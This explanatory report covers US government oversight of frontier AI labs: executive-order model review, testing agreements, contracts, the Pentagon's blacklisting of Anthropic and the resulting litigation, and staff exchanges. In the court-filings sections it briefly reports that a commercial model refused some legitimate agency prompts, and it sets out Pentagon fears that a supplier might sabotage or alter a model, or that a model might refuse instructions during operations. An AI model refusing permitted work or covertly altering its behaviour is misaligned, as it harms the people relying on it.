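# Government involvement in and oversight of frontier AI development

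## What counts as government involvement in a frontier AI lab?

"Government involvement" is a loose term that covers both research grants and legal bans. Governments fund the developers of the most capable AI systems, buy from them, hire their staff, test their models, and occasionally restrict whom they may serve.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains such models, for example OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the Chinese company DeepSeek. The threshold rises as models improve, so a frontier model from 2024 no longer qualifies.

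US policy also has a narrower term, "covered frontier models". Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. A model could lead the world in biology and still fall outside the term. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the meaning of "frontier model" and whether the review was really voluntary as open questions.

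Choosing who can use a model is different from permitting its release, and loose wording confuses the two. Citing two unnamed people, CNBC reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for releases by private companies. Because of this distinction, both accounts could be accurate.

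### The forms of involvement

The table orders forms of involvement by how much control they usually give a government over a lab, from least to most. The examples are generic.

| Form | Example | Usual trace |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | A research ministry gives a lab a grant | Award notice, budget line |
| Purchase | A defence department pays to use a lab's model | Contract notice |
| Exchange of staff | A lab's researcher joins a government testing team for a year | Disclosure form, staff announcement |
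| Testing access | Government evaluators try a model before its release | Press release, a passage in the lab's safety report |
| Informal request | An official phones a lab and asks it to wait | Often none; sometimes a letter or a company statement |
| Binding order | A commerce ministry forbids a lab to serve foreign users | Letter to the lab; a docket entry if the lab sues |
| Licence | The law forbids release until an authority grants a permit | Application, written decision, sometimes a public register |

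The ranking is only a rule of thumb. A government that is a lab's biggest customer may get more from an informal request than its evaluators get from a signed testing agreement. TechTarget, a trade publication, raised this issue about the June order, saying it was unclear whether review would stay voluntary in practice for vendors that work for federal agencies or bid for their contracts.

Government testing is fairly well documented in public, at least the fact that it happens. On May 5, 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025 and renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. By the time of the announcement, it had completed more than 40 evaluations,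 including some of unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This gave the testers deep access, but nothing in the announcement gives them the power to hold a model back.

The best evidence of an informal government request may be the company's own account. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, it wrote of the US government, "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview". The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes the passage to argue that the government's "voluntary" programme is not voluntary. Semafor described the episode as a White House request to limit the release to government-approved users.

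A binding order can be less visible to the public than a request. US export law allows the Commerce Department to tell a single company by letter, known as an is-informed letter, that it needs a licence for specified exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, and that the government does not make them public. The article names this power as the most likely basis for the order that cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. An is-informed letter is both an order and a licence requirement, so the last two rows of the table can overlap.

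Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in the order's section on model review authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Critics worry about de facto licensing, in which companies wait for permission that no law requires. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks reportedly raised this fear in May, and the president called off the first signing of the order. The paper argues that without the order, government access would continue through back channels, case by case and without stable rules. After the order was released, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions. The two worries are compatible, because a written voluntary process can restrain officials and also give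 them a new way to pressure companies.

Some arrangements don't fit neatly into any row. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises the commitments as safety policies, risk reviews, audits and outside evaluations. The accord came with a ceremony but has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out, so it gives the government about as much control as an informal request. Baker Botts also expects the Federal Trade Commission to compel testimony and documents in its investigation of several AI companies. A company would have to answer such a demand but could still release whatever it wanted.

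### Testing, notification, consultation and approval

In a hypothetical case, staff at a lab called Alder spend an hour on March 3 showing a new model to six officials from a technology ministry and give them a summary of test results. The officials ask about misuse in biology, but the ministry sends no reply. Alder launches the model on March 20, and in May a newspaper reports that the government had approved it.

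The meeting proves that six officials knew of the model seventeen days before the public did. If the summary survives, it also proves what Alder told them. The officials had a chance to object, though an objection might have had no effect. Watching a developer's demonstration is not testing, so there is no evidence that the ministry examined the model. There is also no evidence that the officials could have stopped the launch or that they decided anything. They may have stayed silent because the ministry was satisfied, because it had no legal power over Alder, or because the memo was still awaiting review on March 20.

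Small changes to the story call for different words:

- If Alder had only emailed the launch date to the ministry, that would be notification. Information goes one way and nobody owes a reply.
- If the ministry's own staff had run the model through their own trials, that would be testing. Before a release, people in the field call it pre-deployment evaluation. The tester learns something, and gains no power over the release unless a law or contract grants it.
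- If Alder had asked for comments before settling its plans, and stayed free to ignore them, that would be consultation.
- Approval is a decision by a public authority without which the lab may not, or in practice does not, go ahead.

A good way to distinguish approval from other kinds of involvement is to ask what Alder would have done on March 20 if the ministry had said no. If it would have launched anyway, it was not waiting for approval. Because the officials never said no, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a statute, a contract clause, or an internal message telling staff to hold the launch until the ministry answers.

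Some laws do let a company proceed if the government doesn't respond. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the antitrust agencies and wait, usually for 30 days, and they may close the deal if the agencies do nothing. In Executive Order 14409, by contrast, 30 days is the longest time for which a developer would give the government access to a model before other "trusted partners", the organisations that get a restricted model ahead of its general release. The order does not require the developer to wait for an answer.

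### Informal pressure and the US courts

Suppose instead that an official had phoned Alder on March 19 and said that the ministry, which also buys software from the lab, would prefer a later date. Informal pressure is a request that the company has no legal duty to follow but that officials back with an open or implied threat. US lawyers call it jawboning. Officials are allowed to argue, criticise and ask. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes how courts must distinguish attempts to "convince" private parties from attempts to "coerce" them in order to punish or suppress disfavoured speech.

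The Supreme Court dealt with that line twice in 2024. *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* concerned Maria Vullo, who ran the New York department that supervises insurers. The NRA alleged that in 2018 she told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that her department would be less interested in pursuing unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to scale back that business. She then sent letters encouraging the companies she supervised to review their ties to such groups.

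The Supreme Court unanimously held that the complaint plausibly described a violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Officials "cannot attempt to coerce private parties in order to punish or suppress views" they disfavour, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Supreme Court sides with NRA over First Amendment lawsuit* (2024). An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, the Court drew on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) and considered the official's authority, what the official communicated, and how the company reacted.

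In its ruling, the court took the plaintiff's allegations as true, as courts do at that stage. It did not find that Vullo had done any of it. The appeals court dismissed the suit in 2025, according to a report cited in the Wikipedia article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued federal officials for pressuring platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing (a sufficient stake to bring the case), and did not decide whether the pressure was unlawful. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that they had sued "without any concrete link between their injuries and the defendants' conduct" (quoted in Gluck, 2024, *Supreme Court Rules in Jawboning Case*). They needed to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about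 a topic before that platform suppressed a particular plaintiff's posts on it. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts, and had begun moderating those about COVID-19 before the contested messages from officials began.

The case ended in a settlement on March 23, 2026. DiResta (2026) explains in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* that the settlement binds three federal bodies, covers five platforms and protects only the plaintiffs' own speech. Under its terms, nobody may treat it as an admission. The copy from the Missouri Attorney General's Office refers to evidence of "what they characterize as" a coordinated censorship operation, where "they" means the plaintiffs. The settlement therefore records their allegation without establishing it, even though a court approved the document.

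How far these cases apply to AI is unsettled, because both are about speech and it is unclear how much the First Amendment protects releasing a model. A lab under pressure would still be in a better position than the *Murthy* plaintiffs, since the officials would have dealt with it directly. Sperry (2024) concluded in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* that after *Murthy* such pressure may be practically impossible to challenge unless the pressured companies themselves sue. It is doubtful that a frontier lab would want to. Industry representatives told Politico, as relayed by PYMNTS, that they were wary of even pushing the White House for answers, in case export controls followed.

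### Three kinds of non-public record

A document can be unavailable for different reasons, and "secret" is too broad a word to distinguish them. Officials classify a record, placing it under formal secrecy rules, because its release could harm national security. The NSA's benchmark for covered frontier models is classified. Only people with clearance may see a classified record, and a lab that holds a copy cannot simply publish it.

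Commercially confidential records contain a company's protected information, such as its model's design or its unreleased test results. Executive Order 14409 provides for confidentiality, intellectual-property protection and nondisclosure terms when a developer hands over a model. The company can often waive this protection for its own information, so a reporter can ask the company as well as the government.

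Other records are unclassified, but the government chooses not to release them. CAISI's test reports are probably an example. The centre stopped publishing them, and Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. One file may contain all three kinds of material, and outsiders cannot always tell which kind is missing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, but that alone does not mean the framework is classified.

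### The four parts of an approval claim

The statement "The government privately approved the model" combines four claims that each need their own evidence: who decided, what they decided, under what authority, and whether the lab was free to refuse.

Saying that "the government" made a decision is too vague, because officials have different powers. The commerce secretary can impose export controls and the NSA director can designate a covered model, but a White House adviser who phones a lab may have neither power. In *Murthy*, the Supreme Court faulted the appeals court for treating the officials in the case as a unified whole, and it is easy to make the same mistake when writing about "Washington" or "Beijing".

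It also matters what officials decided, since a decision might concern the public release, an earlier preview, a list of customers or a single version of the model. Under Executive Order 14409, developers may work with the government to select trusted partners. A document in which an official accepts a list of those partners would therefore be evidence of government influence over access, but it would not show that anyone had cleared the model for public release.

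The legal authority for a government action may be a statute, a regulation, or a contract clause, or there may be none. Outsiders sometimes have to infer the authority, as Just Security did for the June order from press reports about who had signed it. A decision with no legal basis may still take effect if the company complies, which is what critics of de facto licensing have in mind.

The last question, whether the lab was free to refuse, is the hardest to answer from documents. The Center for American Progress interprets OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 as an effect of the export controls imposed on Anthropic two weeks earlier. The timing fits, and OpenAI had reason to be agreeable after seeing a competitor lose its foreign users. But it may also have had its own reasons for a cautious start, as the platforms in *Murthy* had for moderating posts. OpenAI's statement establishes that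 the government asked and that the company complied, but it doesn't describe what would have happened if the company had refused.

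## What public money do the labs receive, and what control comes with it?

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards worth up to $200 million each to four US frontier labs: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The ceilings add up to $800 million, but outsiders can't tell from that total how much the labs received.

A contract's ceiling is the most the government may spend under it. An obligation, in US budget terms, is the amount the government has legally committed to spend so far. Payment comes later, usually as the company delivers. In June 2025, DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had listed an agreement with OpenAI with a $200 million ceiling and expected completion in July 2026. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 at signing, about 1% of the ceiling. It could commit more later or let the agreement expire with most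 of the ceiling unspent.

Anthropic described its award as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement". Such agreements are exempt from most federal procurement rules, so the two sides have more room to negotiate terms.

The sums are small next to the labs' other income. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was over $20 billion, and Anthropic's was about $9 billion. If the Pentagon had spent the full ceiling on each lab's agreement in one year, it would have supplied at most 1% of OpenAI's revenue and 2.2% of Anthropic's. Spread over the two years of Anthropic's agreement, its share falls to 1.1%. Private capital is a larger source still. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the ceiling, when it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

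The ratio still understates the Pentagon's influence, because it leaves out companies that buy from a lab to supply the Pentagon. Defence contractors build Anthropic's model Claude into their products, and cloud companies resell it to agencies. After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in early 2026, the company estimated that it could lose 50 to 100% of its defence-related revenue. It also estimated that its 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the ceiling. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. These figures come from Anthropic's own evidence, which the government did not rebut, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government also grants security clearances and controls exports, and a lab has to consider those powers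 when it negotiates a contract of any size.

### Token prices, computing and land

Civilian agencies have paid the labs almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, announced that each agency could use a business version of ChatGPT for a year for $1. The GSA agreed to a $1 price with Anthropic the same month, covering all three branches of government. Google then offered its models at 47 cents per agency, and xAI at 42 cents. The labs presumably hoped that civil servants would come to rely on the tools and agencies would renew at full price.

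The government can withdraw a lab's access to federal users even when the contract is worth only a dollar and there is no meaningful payment to withhold. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and GSA suspended the company's models on the agency's shared AI platform the same day.

Public computing programmes in the United States mainly serve university researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the donors to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot, which began in January 2024. They contributed access to their models.

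Support with land and energy is harder to trace to a particular lab. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to speed up permits for large data centres and provide loans, grants and tax incentives for qualifying projects. The Energy Department chose four of its sites for private AI data centres and power plants, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. A lab can benefit from such a site without signing anything with the government, because the company that builds the data centre may hold the lease. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal guarantee for AI infrastructure debt, then said the company was not seeking one.

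### States as shareholders

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Intel supplies the AI industry and is not a frontier lab, but the deal is a precedent for turning public support into shares.

Foreign governments have bought into the labs directly, through sovereign wealth funds and other state-backed investors:

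- **OpenAI:** MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed technology investor, joined the company's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024.
- **xAI:** MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and the Oman Investment Authority took part in its $6 billion round in December 2024. Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, announced a $3 billion investment in February 2026, around the time Elon Musk's SpaceX absorbed xAI.
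- **Anthropic:** The Qatar Investment Authority joined its $13 billion round in September 2025. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC jointly led a $30 billion round in February 2026, in which MGX also invested.

The labs announced who had invested, but not what each fund paid or what rights it received. A small shareholder usually cannot direct a company, but it can decline to invest again, which matters to a business that needs new capital every year. In a memo to staff that *Wired* published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Gulf investors could gain some soft power from the prospect of future investment, and that Anthropic should take the money and hold firm if they asked for more. The memo is good evidence of how one lab saw the risk, but it does not show that any fund has tried to use such power.

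Some governments support a national lab partly to avoid depending on American ones. In December 2024 Canada promised the Toronto company Cohere up to C$240 million, on the condition that Cohere spend it on computing capacity in a new Canadian data centre. The state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada bought shares in Cohere the following year. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in the Paris lab Mistral, and in January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. Abu Dhabi's government fully owns the Technology Innovation Institute, the research body that makes the Falcon models.

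### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

The best-documented dispute over control of a frontier lab began over the permitted uses of Anthropic's Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for Claude Gov allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision.

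In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered an "any lawful use" clause to be included in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so any other lab selling to the Pentagon would face the same demand.

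Amodei defended Anthropic's position by telling the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. He said repeatedly that Anthropic would help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

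The Pentagon saw the dispute as a question of who decides how the armed forces operate. Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on February 24 that their concerns were "understandable" but that no vendor would hold a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. If that account is right, an officer might have needed a company's permission in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026), a think-tank lawyer, argued more mildly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

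Both sides were making requests that a buyer or seller might normally make, and Hegseth could have ended the matter by choosing another vendor. Instead, at the same February 24 meeting, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. This second threat treated the company as essential, even though the first treated it as a danger to national security.

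### The blacklisting

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency in a Truth Social post to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

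The Treasury, the Office of Personnel Management and other agencies quickly cut off access to Anthropic's models, and a State Department message told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". One Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for its non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration. Law firms sent clients alerts suggesting that defence contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

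Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to ban contractors from doing other business with Anthropic, and they did not try to defend the ban in court. It had still given companies a reason to avoid Anthropic for nearly a month, until a judge suspended it on March 26.

Anthropic then received two formal designation letters on March 4, dated the day before. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that one letter relied on Section 3252 of Title 10, which governs the Pentagon's sensitive information systems, and the other on Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Because of the two letters, Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts.

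### OpenAI's contract for classified systems

Within hours of the action against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. The Center for American Progress dates the signing to the following day. The two accounts may describe different moments, since a company can announce an agreement before signing the final text.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon reflected a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and the principle that humans are responsible for the use of force. Those sound like the limits Anthropic had asked for, but the excerpts OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes, and their limits on weapons and surveillance largely followed existing law and policy. OpenAI said it would also keep its own safeguards, run the models only in the cloud and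 involve staff with security clearances. Within days, after criticism, it announced additional wording to rule out the intentional surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold even if the law allowed the use, while OpenAI accepted the lawful-use standard and relied on legal limits, contract wording and technical safeguards. In an internal memo of February 27, later published by the news site The Information, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had agreed to "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his verdict is weak evidence about how they work. The contract excerpts OpenAI published are better evidence, but OpenAI chose them, and readers cannot check how the clauses interact without the whole contract.

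The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI signed after taking note of what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI certainly knew about the threat, as did everyone else in the industry. It may have signed under pressure, or it may have been negotiating anyway and found the terms acceptable.

### What the court filings revealed

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9, 2026, and the lawsuit forced the government to produce its internal record. Until then, the public had relied mostly on social media posts, company statements and anonymous briefings.

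The government's entire reasoning for the designation was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the outcome. Pentagon regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael, who oversees research and engineering, wrote the assessment instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over AI supply-chain assessments after a reorganisation, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation.

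In the memo Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during combat. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could do neither. Once it hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The usage policy applied only by contract, so the company could not enforce it by technical means. The government did not rebut this evidence. By the summer its lawyers said the Pentagon's true concern was that Anthropic might tamper with a future model before delivering it, not that it had real-time access. The Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before they approve it for use, and the government offered no evidence that these tests would miss sabotage.

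An email that also came to light shows that Michael sent Amodei updated contract language on the morning of March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had called the company an unacceptable national security threat. An official can keep bargaining with a supplier he distrusts, particularly if he hopes to remove the reason for the distrust, but it is hard to see how a new clause would have stopped a company that was prepared to sabotage its own model.

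The filings also showed that the Pentagon had trusted Anthropic before the dispute. It had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the two prohibitions already in place, and had not identified a supply-chain risk before March 2, 2026. In April, after the designation, Amodei and White House officials discussed possible collaboration on Mythos, a new model with strong cyber capabilities.

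Some of the evidence helped the Pentagon. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive also questioned a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. The judge's account does not name or date the operation. According to Adevărul, citing Al Jazeera, the armed forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

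### Two statutes and two rulings

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case in federal district court, sided with Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the president's and Hegseth's actions were retaliation for protected speech, and that the company should have had notice and a chance to respond. She also held that the designation under Section 3252 was unlawful, because that law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she did not consider arguing openly for contract terms to be sabotage.

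Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the FASCSA designation two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that FASCSA covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and the majority read it as requiring no hostile intent.

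| | Section 3252 designation | FASCSA designation |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court and date | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
| Result | Unlawful, permanent injunction | Upheld, 2–1 |
| Finding on motive | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Finding on missing notice | Violated due process | Harmless error |
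| Position in November 2026 | Blocked | In force, rehearing request pending |

The different wording of the statutes explains only part of the split. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit did not dispute that Section 3252 requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. But the two courts looked at the same events and disagreed about why the Pentagon acted.

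Lin relied on timing and language. The prohibitions had been in place for two years without trouble, the private emails were respectful, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal, in posts about the company's "arrogance" and ideology. Michael's memo also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the refusal of the clause had prompted the designation. Hegseth's ultimatum supports that view, since he tied the threat to the clause. But that view makes the claim of a security risk harder to accept, because a company capable of poisoning its models would be no safer if it had signed the clause. Both motives may also have played a part, with the refusal starting the dispute and the publicity making the response harsher.

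The courts also differed on what counts as a risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim about manipulation after deployment, but that the D.C. Circuit found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also gave weight to the refusals at the health agency and the questions about the military operation. Steptoe adds that the majority accepted the Pentagon's worry that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during active operations. That worry is reasonable for a military customer, but it applies to every lab, because they all train their models and any of them could produce one that refuses an instruction. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

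If the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, the Pentagon can use FASCSA against a domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with military needs, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out. A lab negotiating its usage policy could then lose both the contract under negotiation and its place in the products of every defence contractor.

### The position in late 2026

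Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Its lawyers argue that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small sample, however, and the court could rehear the case and still rule against Anthropic.

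The same court had shown some deference to the Pentagon in April, when it declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict.

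The upheld designation matters more to contractors than the blocked one. National Law Review advises them to treat the exclusion as an active requirement. Mondaq describes the obligation more narrowly, saying that a contractor has no duty to remove Anthropic's products until a Pentagon contracting officer directs it to in writing. Contracting officers had already begun asking some contractors to certify that they did not use the products, and the Pentagon had set itself a September 30 deadline to end all Anthropic-related activities.

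It is less clear whether the Pentagon itself has stopped using Claude. Michael told CNBC on November 20, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That answer leaves room for other uses. He also said Anthropic forbids the use of Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would be broader than the two prohibitions over which negotiations broke down, and he cited no contract clause to support the claim.

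If Anthropic won at the full court, the Pentagon would still not have to buy anything from it. Lin's injunction leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary means and choose another supplier. Amodei had offered to help with such a switch before the deadline.

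## Who moves between governments and the labs?

People as well as money link governments to the labs. In June 2025 the US Army made OpenAI's chief product officer a lieutenant colonel in its reserve, and he kept his job at the company. A year earlier, OpenAI had appointed a former NSA director to its board. In October 2025 a former British prime minister got clearance to advise Anthropic.

The terms of these arrangements vary widely. A secondment is a temporary posting after which the original employer expects the person back. US law lets the Pentagon swap staff with companies this way. The company keeps paying its employee, who must obey federal conflict-of-interest law and may not see non-public information of commercial value to the company. But the moves with the fullest public record are of other kinds, with rules that are looser or harder to check.

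| Form | Who pays | Main ethics rules | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | Usually the home employer | The host's conflict rules and the exchange agreement | Often only a staff announcement |
| Part-time public appointment | The government, or nobody | Conflict-of-interest law, unless the government waives it | Sometimes the waiver |
| Reserve commission | The military for time served, the company otherwise | Recusal, legal review of tasks | Names; the financial form is confidential |
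| Advisory post at a lab | The lab | Limits on lobbying after public office | In Britain, a published letter for ex-ministers and the most senior officials |
| Board seat | The company, if it pays its directors | Duty to the company, limits on lobbying former colleagues | Company announcement |
| Ordinary job change | The new employer | Recusal on the way in, lobbying limits on the way out | Financial reports for senior US officials, little for junior staff |

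### Officers with company jobs

The U.S. Army swore in four executives on June 13, 2025, as the first members of a reserve unit called Detachment 201. The Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) lists them as Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab; and Shyam Sankar of the defence software company Palantir.

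The pay is trivial for people in their position. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) puts it at about $10,000 a year, and Sankar, who had sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock the year before, pledged to donate his pay to a soldiers' charity. But the executives do get regular contact with senior officers. Three more joined in June 2026, none of them from a frontier lab. Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026) reports that they signed eight-year contracts and must serve at least 112 hours a year.

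Accounts of the ethics rules have changed. In 2025 Military.com reported that the four would not recuse themselves from business dealings with the Pentagon, and that there was almost no systematic oversight of the conflict of interest. An Army spokesman said they would make no purchasing decisions. A year later, DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reported that another spokesman called recusal mandatory in any matter that affects an officer's financial interests. He also listed a confidential financial disclosure form, annual ethics training and a legal review of each task.

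The Army may have tightened the rules between the two accounts. The accounts may also describe different roles, since a reservist can recuse himself from a purchase as an officer and still sell to the Pentagon for his company. The forms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which matters an officer should avoid. The Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group, has asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the appointments, according to The Next Web.

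The Army has described the work only in outline. The first four advised on munitions supply-chain data, investment in the Army's own factories, autonomous systems and defence against drones, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). None of this involves buying language models, though advice on autonomous systems could easily affect what the Army later buys and from whom. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement came within days of the ceremony, but the two sides had presumably negotiated it before Weil took his oath. By June 2026 the Army was describing Weil as OpenAI's former chief product officer.

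### White House advisers and their waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee until March 2026. That status lets outside experts work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private careers. The government did not pay Sacks, according to a reposted copy of a New York Times investigation, *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025).

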